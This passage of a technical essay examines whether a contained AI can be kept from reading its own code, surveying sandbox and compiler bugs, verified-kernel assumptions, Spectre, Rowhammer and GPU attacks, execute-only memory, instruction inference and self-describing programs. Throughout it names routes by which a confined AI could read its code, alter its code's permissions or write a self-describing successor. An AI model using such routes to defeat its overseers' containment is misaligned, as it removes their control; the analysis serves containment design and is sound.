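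Another October entry is for the engine's failure to check the type of results that a host received from a module through a callback. A malicious module could use this to overwrite about 16 kilobytes of the host's stack, including return addresses. Unlike the compiler errors, this one was in the code that connects modules to the host.

stack.watch also lists a flaw from November in another engine, WebAssembly Micro Runtime. A module could declare a 64-bit global variable with an invalid initial value, and the engine left four bytes from the host's stack in it for the module to read. This is almost the leak in the earlier example of a compiler that leaves code in a variable without an initial value. The difference is that WebAssembly's rules don't allow such a variable, and the engine failed to enforce them.

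By mid-November 2026, stack.watch had counted 65 vulnerabilities for the year in the Bytecode Alliance's projects, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Some of these flaws are years old, and the developers now have much better tools for finding them, so the increase doesn't show that the software got worse. But operators who used Wasmtime in 2025 were relying on an engine with dozens of unreported flaws.

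### Compilers with proofs

Bugs are also common in compilers other than Cranelift. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested ordinary C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The programs avoid C's undefined operations, so each should print the same result whichever compiler is used. If the results differ, at least one compiler has made an error. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested turned some valid program into wrong code without a warning.

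CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, did much better. By early 2011, the researchers had tested it for about six years of processor time, and it was the only compiler whose latest version gave them no wrong code. The errors they had found in earlier versions were in parts that the proof didn't cover. One arose because the description of the PowerPC processor left out a rule that a certain number in an instruction must fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that no PowerPC processor can run. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into bytes, rejected it.

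*Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert's correctness theorem. If CompCert accepts a source program that never performs an undefined operation, the compiled program behaves in one of the ways that C allows for the source. Behaviour here means whether the program stops and what it exchanges with the outside world, such as system calls. The proof ends at assembly language, so it doesn't cover the assembler or the linker.

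The condition about undefined operations means that CompCert's theorem gives no protection against a hostile C programmer. Both of the earlier ways for a C program to read its code, the bad table index and the converted function pointer, involve undefined operations. In CompCert's model of C, the program goes wrong at that point, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens next.

*CakeML: A Verified Implementation of ML* (Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, 2014) is closer to what Broolucks had in mind. It presents a compiler for a large part of Standard ML, which has no operation that turns a function into bytes. The type system rules out undefined behaviour, so the theorem covers every program that passes the type checker. The theorem also extends to the bytes that the processor executes, which CompCert's does not. The researchers ran the compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant,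 which gave them a proof about its object code as well. Within about a year of the LessWrong thread, a realistic language thus had the kind of conformance proof that Broolucks hoped for.

The theorem implies most of the noninterference requirement for code. A CakeML program's outputs depend only on its source and on what it receives from outside. If two correct compilers translate the same source into c1 and c2, both versions print the same values, so Out(c1, x) = Out(c2, x) unless one runs out of memory, in which case the theorem allows the object code to stop early. When it stops can depend on how much space the compiled code uses, so a program that someone restarts after each failure could gain a little information about its object code. The theorem also doesn't cover timing.

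The theorem also relies on assumptions about the processor and the foreign functions the program uses to read files or print text. As with WebAssembly's host functions, a foreign function can give the program its own object code without contradicting the theorem.

### What a correct compiler can reveal

A compiler can preserve a program's behaviour and still expose a secret that the source code protects. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives the example of a program that overwrites a password with zeros after using it. The program never reads those zeros, so an optimising compiler may delete the instructions that write them. The output is the same, but the password stays in memory, where other code may read it.

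A compiler can also change a program's timing. Cryptographers write programs whose running time doesn't depend on the key, often by avoiding branches. A compiler may put a branch back to make the program faster. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, modified CompCert and proved that their version preserves this property. They needed a new proof because CompCert's original theorem doesn't cover timing.

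Secure compilation is the study of compilers that preserve security properties as well as behaviour. Much of it deals with programs that run alongside other code. CompCert's and CakeML's main theorems cover complete programs, but real programs share memory with libraries that were built with other compilers and aren't bound by the source language's rules.

Abadi (1999), in *Protection in Programming-Language Translations*, proposed full abstraction as a standard for compilers. Two pieces of a program are contextually equivalent if no surrounding program can distinguish them. A compiler is fully abstract if two pieces are contextually equivalent in the source language exactly when their translations are equivalent in this sense in the target language. An attacker who can write machine code then learns no more about a piece of a program than someone who can only write source code.

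In Standard ML, a doubling function can be written as n + n or 2 * n, and the two versions are equivalent. A compiler may translate the first into an addition and the second into a shift, which have different bytes. If the surrounding machine code can read those bytes, it can distinguish the two versions, so the compiler isn't fully abstract. To avoid this, the compiler would have to produce identical object code for all equivalent functions. No compiler can do that, because we could then decide whether any two functions are equivalent by compiling both and comparing the bytes, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide this.

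The hardware therefore has to make the function's bytes unreadable. Execute-only memory or CHERI's execute-only capabilities let the surrounding code call the function but not read it, which makes full abstraction possible again if timing is ignored. A language that shares its memory with foreign code needs both hardware permissions and language rules to keep its functions opaque, although the two are often treated as alternatives.

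### What the seL4 proofs cover

Hardware permissions protect the code only if the kernel sets them correctly. Ordinary kernels contain millions of lines of code, and an error almost anywhere in them can give a program access to all memory. seL4 is a much smaller kernel that leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle to prove its 8,700 lines of C correct. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. It exposed 144 defects in the code, whereas earlier testing had found 16.

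The central theorem is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's specification allows everything the C code does. The kernel therefore never writes past the end of an array or follows a bad pointer. If the specification requires the kernel to reject a request to change a page's permissions, the kernel rejects it.

Later proofs establish security properties for systems configured according to an access policy. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that a program can't change data unless the policy allows it. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves confidentiality as a form of noninterference between parts of the system that the policy keeps separate.

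The problem with step-by-step development described earlier arose in the confidentiality proof. The original specification left some of the kernel's choices open, and an implementation could have let those choices depend on a secret. The researchers therefore had to write a specification that settles those choices in advance. They also added a scheduler that runs each part of the system on a fixed timetable, so one part couldn't signal to another by changing how the kernel shares out the processor.

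All of these results are about C code, which GCC still has to compile. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) proves, function by function, that GCC's output matches the C source, without verifying GCC itself. As with proof-carrying code, an error in the compiler then makes the proof fail.

The proofs have assumptions that their developers state openly:

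- The processor and other hardware work as described.
- The kernel's hand-written assembly code is correct.
- The code that starts the kernel sets it up properly.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent address translations.
- Devices that can access memory without going through the processor are trusted or kept under control.

The confidentiality theorem also leaves out timing. A program that learns something by measuring how long its own loads take doesn't contradict it.

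seL4's confidentiality proofs don't rule out an AI reading its own object code when that code is mapped into the AI's part of the system, because the access policy lets each part do anything with its own memory. If the designer puts the program files, the debugger and the backups in other parts, the theorem guarantees that the AI can't get at them through the kernel. Hiding the code that the AI is running still requires execute-only pages and a proof that takes them into account.

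### Bugs around verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for errors in software that others had already proved correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* covers three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. By reviewing and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others caused servers to return wrong results to clients.

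None of the 16 bugs was in a verified protocol implementation. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network and the file system. Three were in specifications, which allowed unintended behaviour. Two were in the verification tools, where a bug can let an incorrect program pass.

These results partly support verification, because the proofs seem to have eliminated the errors they targeted. They also suggest that an adversary should look for errors in the shim and the specification. In a system that hides an AI's code, the shim would be the host functions for files and messages, and the specification would be the list of reads that count as reads of the code. A designer could leave a backup copy of the code off that list, and no proof would reveal the omission. The study is small and covers only research prototypes, so its proportions may not hold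 for other software.

The out-of-date model of Cranelift adds another possibility, an error in code that the proof was supposed to cover.

### Java's sandbox

People have already relied on a typed language to contain hostile programs on a very large scale. Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995, and browsers soon used it to run applets, small programs that came with web pages. An applet arrived as bytecode, and a verifier checked its types before it ran. Java bytecode has no instruction that loads from an arbitrary address, so an applet couldn't read the object code that the Java system made from it. However, a Java program can usually get its own bytecode by requesting its class file from the system.

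A component called the Security Manager controlled access to files, the network and other resources. When code tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked the chain of function calls that had led to the request, and normally every function in the chain needed permission. Trusted library code could use its own permission for a request, and the Security Manager then did not check the library's callers. This let an applet draw text, for instance, without permission to open the font files.

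Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016) collected 87 exploits for *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* and traced them to nine weaknesses. Many of these involved the Java library, where some functions checked only their immediate caller instead of the whole call chain. An attacker could therefore have a trusted function make the call. Other exploits gained access to internal classes that applets were not supposed to use.

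Library code can break an otherwise sound type system, as a 2012 flaw in Java showed. Java's library includes a class for arrays shared by several threads. For speed, the class stored elements through an internal operation that skips the type check, without checking that the array could hold any kind of object. An attacker could therefore put an object of one type where Java expected another, and use the mismatch to switch off the Security Manager. The Flashback malware spread this way to about 600,000 Macs, according to an estimate by the security company Doctor Web.

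Browsers eventually dropped applets. In Java 17, released in 2021, Java's developers marked the Security Manager for removal, and *JEP 486: Permanently Disable the Security Manager* (OpenJDK, 2024) took effect with Java 24 in March 2025. Few programs still used the Security Manager, but the developers had to maintain permission checks for it in more than a thousand library methods. Java is still type-safe, but its developers abandoned the attempt to keep hostile code and a large trusted library in the same process.

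They recommend containers, virtual machines and the operating system's own restrictions instead. Fastly also puts operating-system protections around its WebAssembly sandbox. A program that escapes the language's sandbox is still subject to the kernel's page and file permissions, so the load from 0x1234 would fault if that memory were execute-only.

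## Hardware leaks and faults that proofs leave out

The proofs for WebAssembly, CakeML and seL4 assume that the hardware works as its manual describes. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does to registers and memory, but leaves out most of what the chip does to run instructions faster. A program can exploit these shortcuts to learn the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read. Memory errors can also change a stored value without any instruction writing to it. In both cases the proof is still valid, but the machine doesn't meet the proof's assumptions.

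### A load that runs before its check

A value from main memory can take several hundred processor cycles to arrive. If the program's next branch depends on that value, the processor guesses which way the branch will go, usually from how it went before, and starts executing the instructions there. This is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor restores its registers and takes the other path.

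Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that this clean-up is incomplete. A load also copies the bytes at its address into the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Those bytes can stay in the cache even if the processor discards the load.

Suppose the four-line program with the bounds check keeps the limits of the data region in main memory, and r has been within them many times but is now 0x1234. While the processor waits for the limits to load, it may guess that the check will pass again and run line 3, which loads four bytes of the program's code. It discards those bytes once the comparison fails.

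The first load alone reveals nothing new, since the cache shows only that something was loaded from 0x1234, an address the program supplied. But the next instruction may use the loaded value to choose which table entry to load. If the processor starts this second load before it corrects its guess, the chosen entry ends up in the cache. The program can later time its loads from the table, and the entry that loads fastest reveals the value.

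According to the processor's manual, the load from 0x1234 never happened. The proof that r is in the data region whenever line 3 runs is still correct, because the rules of logic it uses describe a processor that doesn't execute instructions speculatively.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed the problem on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read the memory of the browser running it. Meltdown, a related flaw found mainly in Intel processors, also bypasses the kernel's permissions. When a program loads from a forbidden page, the processor raises a fault, but on affected chips later instructions may already have used the value.

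### The V8 team's conclusion

The engineers of V8, which runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Google's Chrome browser, spent more than a year attacking and repairing their own software. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) concluded that speculative flaws "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" on the hardware of the time. They argued that in most languages with a clock, a programmer can write a well-typed procedure that reads any address in the same address space. Watt's soundness theorem for WebAssembly would still hold for this procedure, because the theorem covers only the steps in the language's definition.

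Their argument starts from the difference between a processor's visible state, the registers and memory described in its manual, and its hidden state, such as the cache and the record of past branches. A processor is correct if its visible state is always right. The same visible state can occur with many hidden states, some of which make the next instructions run faster. A program that can measure the difference in speed can therefore learn about the hidden state, including what a discarded load left there.

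A coarse clock doesn't prevent this. On a 3-GHz processor, a value in the fastest cache arrives about 3 nanoseconds sooner than one in the next cache, while most languages offer clocks that tick every 1,000 nanoseconds. But a program can repeat the measurement a few hundred times until the differences add up to one tick. It can also build its own clock from memory that two threads share. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that repetition can expose nearly any useful optimisation, and that the only complete remedy may be operations that always take the same time. An AI without a clock might still time its operations by exchanging messages with someone who has one.

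The test programs leaked more than a kilobyte per second in C++, with 99.99% accuracy, and more than 10 bytes per second in JavaScript with a coarse clock. The example program could copy its 4,096 bytes of code in about four seconds at the C++ rate or about seven minutes at the JavaScript rate.

### Repairs in software, browsers and processors

The V8 team tried several changes to the code that their compiler produces:

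| Change | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch, so that later loads wait | 2.8× |
| Replacing indirect jumps with a sequence that avoids guessing their targets | 1.52× |
| Making every load depend on whether earlier guesses were right | 19% |
| Forcing array indexes into range | 10% |
| Forcing WebAssembly addresses into linear memory | 10–20% |

The last two repairs use arithmetic instead of a branch, as software fault isolation does. The instructions that turn 0x1234 into 0x8234 run whichever way the processor predicts a branch will go, so a wrong prediction there can't bypass them. But processors also predict where indirect jumps lead, and may jump past the arithmetic. They may also run a load before an earlier store to the same address has finished, so that the load returns an old value. The team found no practical way to prevent these early loads in software. The repairs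 were also fragile. A V8 engineer once accidentally removed some of them by adding an optimisation to the compiler.

Chrome therefore moved to site isolation, which puts pages from different websites in different processes. This design relies on the processor and the kernel, rather than the language, to keep secrets apart, and assumes they stop a program from reaching memory outside its own address space. It used about 10 to 13% more memory when Google introduced it in 2018. Firefox adopted a similar design in 2021. Browsers had switched off shared memory because programs could use it as a clock, and later restored it for pages that accept stricter isolation.

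Running an AI's code in a separate process can protect the host's secrets from that code, but it can't hide the code from the AI. To run, the code has to be in that process's address space, where these attacks can read it.

Processor makers have closed some of the routes. Intel and AMD added a setting that stops loads from running ahead of earlier stores, although it was off by default, and Arm added instructions for the same purpose. Many newer chips also block Meltdown. But new optimisations make processors speculate in new ways. AMD's Zen 3 processors, for example, predict which earlier store a load will match. *PROSPECT* (Daniel, Bognar and colleagues, 2023) also cites research showing that the main hardware defences against attacks on predicted jump targets don't work. A type system alone is still a weak way to hide code on an ordinary processor.

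### Execute-only memory and Lixom

Spectre works on memory that the program could read with an ordinary load. Execute-only code can't be read that way, so an attack's success depends on whether the processor blocks the load before it passes the bytes to later instructions or, as with Meltdown, afterwards.

In *Lixom* (2025), Hornetz, Gerlach and Schwarz protect encryption keys by writing each key into instructions as a constant. They use Intel's extended page tables to make those instructions execute-only, so that even the virtual machine's kernel can't read them.

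Hornetz and colleagues found in experiments that execute-only memory blocks direct reads even during speculation. They also tested an Intel Core i7-7700K, an older processor vulnerable to Meltdown and the similar Foreshadow attack, and found that attacks of this type did not expose the protected keys. Such attacks take values from the fastest data cache or from small buffers that loads and stores pass through, and instruction fetches don't directly fill any of these. Code and data do share the second-level cache, but the researchers know of no such attack that reads from it.

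The same reasoning should apply to an AI's code if that code never enters the data cache. However, a loader usually writes the code into memory as data before the kernel makes it execute-only. Some of the code may still be in the data cache when the program starts, so the host should clear the cache first.

Some attacks also leak the contents of the processor's large vector registers, where Lixom keeps keys while using them, and stopping these attacks requires updates from the processor's maker. Hornetz and colleagues exclude attacks that cause memory errors. They also stress that they aim to protect keys, not to prevent code disclosure, because an attacker who controls the kernel can interrupt the code and infer its instructions from changes in the registers.

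A second version, Lixom-Light, uses memory protection keys. It assumes an attacker in another process, who can at most make the protected program execute WRPKRU speculatively. This doesn't help the attacker, because later memory accesses wait until WRPKRU is no longer speculative. Like other uses of protection keys, Lixom-Light can't hide code from an AI that runs WRPKRU itself.

The protection adds little overhead once it is in place. AES encryption ran about as fast as in OpenSSL, while a message-authentication routine was 13.4% slower. A web server that constantly sets up new keys handled about 18% fewer requests. An AI's code would need this set-up only when the program is loaded, so the overhead should be smaller.

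### Proofs that allow for wrong guesses

If the code has to stay readable, a designer can try to prove that the processor's wrong guesses reveal nothing about it. *SPECTECTOR* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2018) defines the necessary property, speculative noninterference. The definition assumes an observer who sees the address of every memory access and the target of every jump, including those the processor later discards. If two starting states look the same to this observer on a processor that never guesses, they must also look the same on one that does.

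In the example, the secret is the four bytes at 0x1234. Without speculation, the program skips line 3 and the observer sees the same thing whatever the bytes are. When the processor guesses wrong, the address of the second load depends on those bytes, so the program fails the test.

Spectector, the researchers' tool, assumes that the processor mispredicts every branch, so its analysis also covers real branch predictors, which are sometimes right. The researchers tested it on 15 short vulnerable programs, each compiled in 16 ways, for a total of 240 compiled programs. Clang and Intel's compiler can put barriers after branches, and Spectector proved all 60 compiled programs with these barriers secure. One version of Microsoft's compiler, with its own protection and optimisation switched on, left leaks in 12 of the 15 programs, and a later version left leaks in eight.

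Nearly all the proofs took less than 30 seconds, but larger software is much harder to verify. When Guarnieri and colleagues ran Spectector on the Xen hypervisor, only 13 of its 3,959 functions stayed within the limits they had set and used only instructions the tool supported. The results also depend on the model of the processor, which includes wrong guesses about the direction of branches but not about jump targets or stores. Spectector thus replaces the assumption that a processor never guesses with a more realistic one, but verification takes work and the compiler's protections may slow the program.

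Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, showed how to use older tools for such proofs. They rewrite the program so that each branch follows the next entry in a list supplied by the attacker, instead of its own condition. They prove that the original program is safe under speculation exactly when the rewritten one is safe without it. A program is safe in this sense if its branches and the addresses it accesses don't depend on secrets. The main theorem covers wrong guesses at branches, and they also discuss an extension to loads that execute before earlier stores.

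Proof-carrying code could use the same idea. Suppose a host requires that even discarded loads stay in the data region. In the rewritten four-line program, reaching line 3 no longer implies that r is at least 0x8000, because the attacker's list may have sent the program there. The formula is therefore false for r = 0x1234, so the host refuses the program. The version that uses AND and OR to force the address into the data region still passes, because its formula is true for every r.

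### Processors that track secrets

Hardware could make the original proofs sufficient again. In some research designs, the processor marks any value it loads speculatively (on a guess) and delays instructions that could reveal the value until it knows whether the guess was right. Daniel and colleagues explain that software on such a processor only has to stay inside its permitted memory in normal execution, and the hardware keeps speculation from leaking what is outside. This is enough to hide code from a program that never has a legitimate reason to load it.

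Encryption software needs more protection, because it does load its keys. Daniel and colleagues designed ProSpeCT to protect such secrets too. The programmer has to label the memory that holds them, make sure branches and addresses don't depend on them, and write them to unlabelled memory only when deliberately releasing them. The processor carries the labels through every calculation and stops instructions from revealing labelled values during speculation. The proof covers all known Spectre attacks. It excludes programs that modify their own code, and Meltdown, which the researchers expect processor makers to fix separately.

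The researchers added the design to a small RISC-V processor on a programmable chip. The modified processor used 17% more of the chip's logic tables and 6% more registers, and its longest signal path became 2% slower. Programs ran at full speed if only the secrets were labelled, but took 10 to 45% longer if all memory was labelled. The proof is about a mathematical model, and the researchers checked the circuit only by running sample attacks on it.

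If the AI's code is the secret, the kernel would have to set the labels, since a hostile program could leave them out. The host would also need a proof that the program never loads the labelled bytes in normal execution.

Time protection, an extension of seL4's approach, aims to prevent leaks between programs by stopping one program from affecting another's timing. The kernel gives each part of the system its own share of the large caches, clears the smaller ones when it switches between parts, and pads the switch to a fixed length. This leaves each part with less cache, and the processor spends time clearing and waiting. The hardware also has to let the kernel clear all the hidden state that matters, and many processors don't. Time protection could stop an AI from learning another program's secrets, but in the example the same program triggers the load and then times the cache, so the kernel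 has no switch during which to intervene.

### Memory errors and Rowhammer

Every proof in the earlier sections assumes that a load returns whatever the program last stored at that address. In a 2003 experiment with Java, a single wrong bit was enough to defeat the type system. The test program filled memory with objects that contained the addresses of other objects. If an error flipped a bit in one of these addresses, the new address was likely to lead to an object of the wrong type. The program could then make Java treat a chosen integer as an address, which let it read or change any of the process's memory.

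In tests on Java systems from Sun and IBM, a single-bit error in a program's data let the program take control about 70% of the time. The experimenters produced real errors by heating the computer. Their method also threatens proof-carrying code, because a program with a valid proof of safety can still be designed to exploit an error.

Rowhammer lets software cause the errors. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and repeatedly accessing one row can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits. A flip in a page table may expose execute-only code. The example program's code is in physical page 0x7C. Suppose its data is in physical page 0x7D, which differs by one bit. If that bit flips in the entry for page 8, a load from 0x8234 returns the code bytes at 0x1234. The permissions on page 1 don't help, because the program is reading through page 8. In Lixom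 the load would still fault because the hypervisor's table protects the physical page, but a flip in that table could remove this protection too.

Manufacturers added defences to later generations of memory, with limited success. In 2021, the Blacksmith attack flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules its developers tested. In 2025, an attack called Phoenix did the same in all 15 DDR5 modules tested, although SK Hynix made all of them.

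### Graphics processors and error correction

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and page tables. GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU, came in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, a single flipped bit on an Nvidia RTX A6000 cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

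Three attacks published in April 2026, GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, use flipped bits to take over a GPU's page tables. GeForge can read and write the GPU's memory, and it produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000, according to figures quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. An IOMMU, a unit that checks memory accesses from devices, can limit what a GPU may do to main memory. This stops GeForge and GDDRHammer from taking over the rest of the computer, but not GPUBreach, which first gains access to GPU memory and then exploits bugs in the GPU's driver to control the main processor (ThaiCERT, *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise*, 2026). An AI that got this far could change the permissions on its own code.

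Error-correcting memory makes it much more likely that a load returns the right value. It stores extra bits with each group of data bits. The usual codes can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two, but three or more may go unnoticed. AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* recommends the feature for graphics cards with GDDR6 memory, where the hardware either repairs a flipped bit or reports it. On the RTX A6000, error correction uses about 6% of the memory and can slow AI workloads by up to 10%. An attacker will usually cause many harmless flips before a useful one, so a host can improve its chances of stopping an attack by halting any program that is running when the hardware reports repeated errors.

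## Learning the code without reading it

Suppose the kernel keeps the code execute-only, the compiler is correct, the processor leaks nothing, and no file or debugger gives the program a copy. A load from 0x1234 then always fails. But the program's behaviour still depends on its instructions, so someone who watches it closely may be able to work them out. The program's makers may also have put a description of the code in its data, or the program may be able to write a replacement for itself.

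### Inferring instructions from their effects

In *Taking a Look into Execute-Only Memory*, Schink and Obermaier (2019) recovered hidden code from microcontrollers, small chips that contain both a processor and its memory. Several companies often write software for the same chip, and execute-only memory lets one company install a library that the next can call but not read. The researchers acted as a dishonest second company that has physical access to the chip and can attach a debugger and run its own code with full privileges.

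The hidden library uses the same registers and working memory as all other code on the chip. An attacker can therefore set these to chosen values, let the processor execute a single hidden instruction, and see what changed.

In the researchers' illustration, register r0 contains 0x23 before the hidden instruction runs and 0x42 afterwards. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, goes from 0x806 to 0x808, so the hidden instruction is two bytes long. It may have added 0x1F to r0, copied 0x42 into r0, or loaded 0x42 from memory. It can't be a branch, because branches on these processors never change r0.

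Another run with a different starting value rules out some of these possibilities. If r0 starts at 0x50, adding 0x1F gives 0x6F, while an instruction that puts the constant 0x42 in r0 gives 0x42 again. Some instructions, such as a conditional branch that the processor doesn't take, have no visible effect at first, but other starting values usually reveal them. The researchers' software kept a list of the instructions that fitted every result so far, and chose each new set of starting values to shorten the list.

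The method can't distinguish "add r1 to r2" from "add r2 to r1" when both put the sum in r0. These instructions have different bytes but the same effect, so the recovered program may differ from the original and still work. The method also can't distinguish a few rare instructions that have no visible effect, such as those that make the processor finish earlier memory accesses before continuing.

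On a test function from a signal-processing library, recovery took an average of 1.64 seconds per instruction on one chip and 2.33 seconds on another. From these figures, Schink and Obermaier estimated that recovering all the code on either chip would take less than two days, even if the whole memory was execute-only and full of two-byte instructions. At the same speeds, someone could recover the example program's 4,096 bytes in 56 to 80 minutes.

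Some chips don't let a debugger stop the processor inside protected code. For these, the researchers instead set a timer to interrupt the processor just after the hidden instruction, which made it save its registers where they could read them. This method requires privileged code but no debugger. They tested it less thoroughly and did part of the work by hand. They saw no way for the protected code to defend itself, because the attacker runs it one instruction at a time.

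The attack depends on control of the processor's state, which a confined program normally lacks. The program can choose some of its inputs, but it can't stop the processor after each of its own instructions and inspect the registers unless the system helps it, as some systems do. An Intel-compatible processor can raise an exception after every instruction, and an ordinary program can switch this feature on for itself. A Unix-like kernel then normally gives the program a record of its registers. To hide native code, a host has to block this feature as well as the debugging calls.

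A WebAssembly module has no access to the machine's registers. The module can call one of its own functions with many inputs and compare the results, which shows what the function does but not which machine instructions do it. The noninterference requirement allows this kind of testing.

On some chips, the researchers could read the protected code directly instead of inferring it. Kinetis microcontrollers let protected code load constants stored among its own instructions, which avoids the compatibility problem that slowed the adoption of execute-only memory elsewhere. But any load instruction in the protected region could read any address in that region. An attacker could put an address in a register, jump to such a load and get the code at that address. An AI whose own code was in the protected region could do the same with its ordinary loads, so a host should test loads from inside the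 region as well as from outside.

### Guessing the rest from a part

An observer who has seen part of a program can often predict the rest. This weakened Heisenbyte and NEAR, which destroy code once an attacker has read it. They rely on shuffling the code beforehand, so that an attacker can't find out where a gadget is or what it does without reading it, which destroys it.

In *Return to the Zombie Gadgets*, Snow, Rogowski and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes read one copy of the code and use another. For example, a web page can open a second browser tab in a separate process. If both processes contain the same shuffled libraries, the attacker can read the code in the new tab, which destroys that copy, and then use the intact gadgets in the first tab. A page can also make the browser unload a damaged library and load a fresh copy.

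The attacker can also infer a gadget without reading it. Many functions save a few registers when they start and restore them in reverse order before they return. The instructions that restore them make a useful gadget, so the shuffling changes their order. With three registers, there are six possible orders. An attacker who reads the first two instructions that save registers can work out the third, and therefore the order of the restoring instructions, which are still intact.

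Snow and colleagues tested this on 47 libraries from Adobe's PDF readers, which contained 628,907 gadgets. The shuffling left 21.72% of them unchanged, and the attacker could always infer the new form of another 68.72%. In total, 90.44% of the gadgets were available to an attacker who never read them.

Pewny, Koppe and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking and Fixing Destructive Code Read Defenses*, objected that these attacks relied on weak shuffling and on libraries that the system didn't reshuffle each time it loaded them. But they also showed that inference works against stronger shuffling, which moves whole blocks of code. Their attacker has a copy of the original program and reads a few bytes of the shuffled one, just enough to match a single place in the copy. The jumps from there lead to other blocks, so the attacker can follow them to the desired gadget and read only the code on the way.

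To prevent this, the researchers made a byte execute-only if they could establish that it was code, and used destructive reads only for bytes that might be data. Their system slowed a standard set of test programs by 3.95% and browsers by 7.9%.

The attackers in these experiments already had the code and wanted to learn how the computer had arranged it in memory. An AI that has never seen its own code starts out knowing much less. However, most large programs include open-source libraries, and an AI that knows which versions its makers used could get the same libraries elsewhere. Even short pieces of readable code, such as those PXoM leaves in a program, might identify the version. They would reveal much less about code the AI's makers wrote themselves and never published.

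### Programs that contain their own description

A program doesn't have to read or infer its code if it already has a description in its data. This Python program prints its own source text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole program, with %r where the string itself belongs. The expression s % s replaces %r with a quoted copy of s and %% with a single %. The \n produces a line break, and the output is exactly the two lines above.

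Programmers call such a program a quine. By convention, a quine may not take input or open its own file. This one also doesn't use Python's features for inspecting functions, and a similar program is possible in Standard ML, which has no such features. The string is ordinary data that the program can read when it runs, even if its code is execute-only.

A program can do more with its text than print it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, now called the recursion theorem, in 1938. Let Q be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some further input y. For every such Q, there is a program p that does the same on input y as Q does when given p's own text and y:

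p(y) = Q(p, y) for every y.

Q could count the characters in the text, look for slow loops or send the text to another computer. The theorem guarantees that some program does the same with its own text.

The proof shows how to construct p. Write fix(f, x) for the text of a program that takes an input y and runs f on x and y. Getting this text is easy, because it only requires writing x into f as a constant. The construction then has two steps:

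1. Let n be the program that takes x and y and runs Q on fix(x, x) and y.
2. Let p be fix(n, n).

Running p on y means running n on n and y, by the definition of fix. That means running Q on fix(n, n) and y, by the definition of n. Since fix(n, n) is p, p runs Q on p's own text and y. p never reads the memory that holds its code, because it computes its text from a constant, the text of n. The Python program does the same when it fills the template s with s itself.

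The theorem doesn't give every program access to its own text, because whoever builds p needs the text of Q first. An AI that doesn't have its own text therefore can't use the construction to turn itself into a self-describing program. It could still easily write a new program that is self-describing, such as a successor.

Noninterference doesn't rule out self-describing programs either. If two correct compilers translate a quine, both versions print the same source text, so Out(c1, x) = Out(c2, x). A designer therefore has to check what the makers put in the program's data. They may have included part of a description by accident, since many programs contain the names of their functions and source files for error messages. An AI that learned from documents containing its source text might also be able to reproduce some of it.

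### What having the code adds to running it

A designer might let the AI read its code but obfuscate the code so thoroughly that reading it doesn't help. An obfuscator turns a program into another that computes the same function but is hard to understand. Ideally, someone who has the obfuscated program could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it on inputs of their choice.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They presented the result in 2001 and published a longer version in 2012. The proof begins with two programs, C and D, which both contain the same two secret random numbers, a and b:

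- C takes a number. It returns b if the number is a, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes the text of a program and runs that program on a for a limited time. It returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has both texts can give C to D, which returns 1. Scrambling doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled C still turns a into b and the scrambled D still checks whether it does.

Someone who can only run the programs has no text of C to give to D. They could write their own program that turns a into b, but they don't know either number. They could also send numbers to C, but C returns 0 until they guess a. If a is a random 128-bit number, each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

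If someone replaces C with a program that always returns 0, a person with the texts notices at once, because D returns 0 when it runs the replacement, but a person who can only run the programs would almost certainly never find out. The texts, however well scrambled, therefore reveal a fact that running the programs does not.

To get a result about single programs, Barak and colleagues combined the two into one. They showed that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then there are programs whose original source anyone can quickly reconstruct from the code of any working version. Someone who can only run such a program can't reconstruct its source, or even predict a certain bit of it noticeably better than chance.

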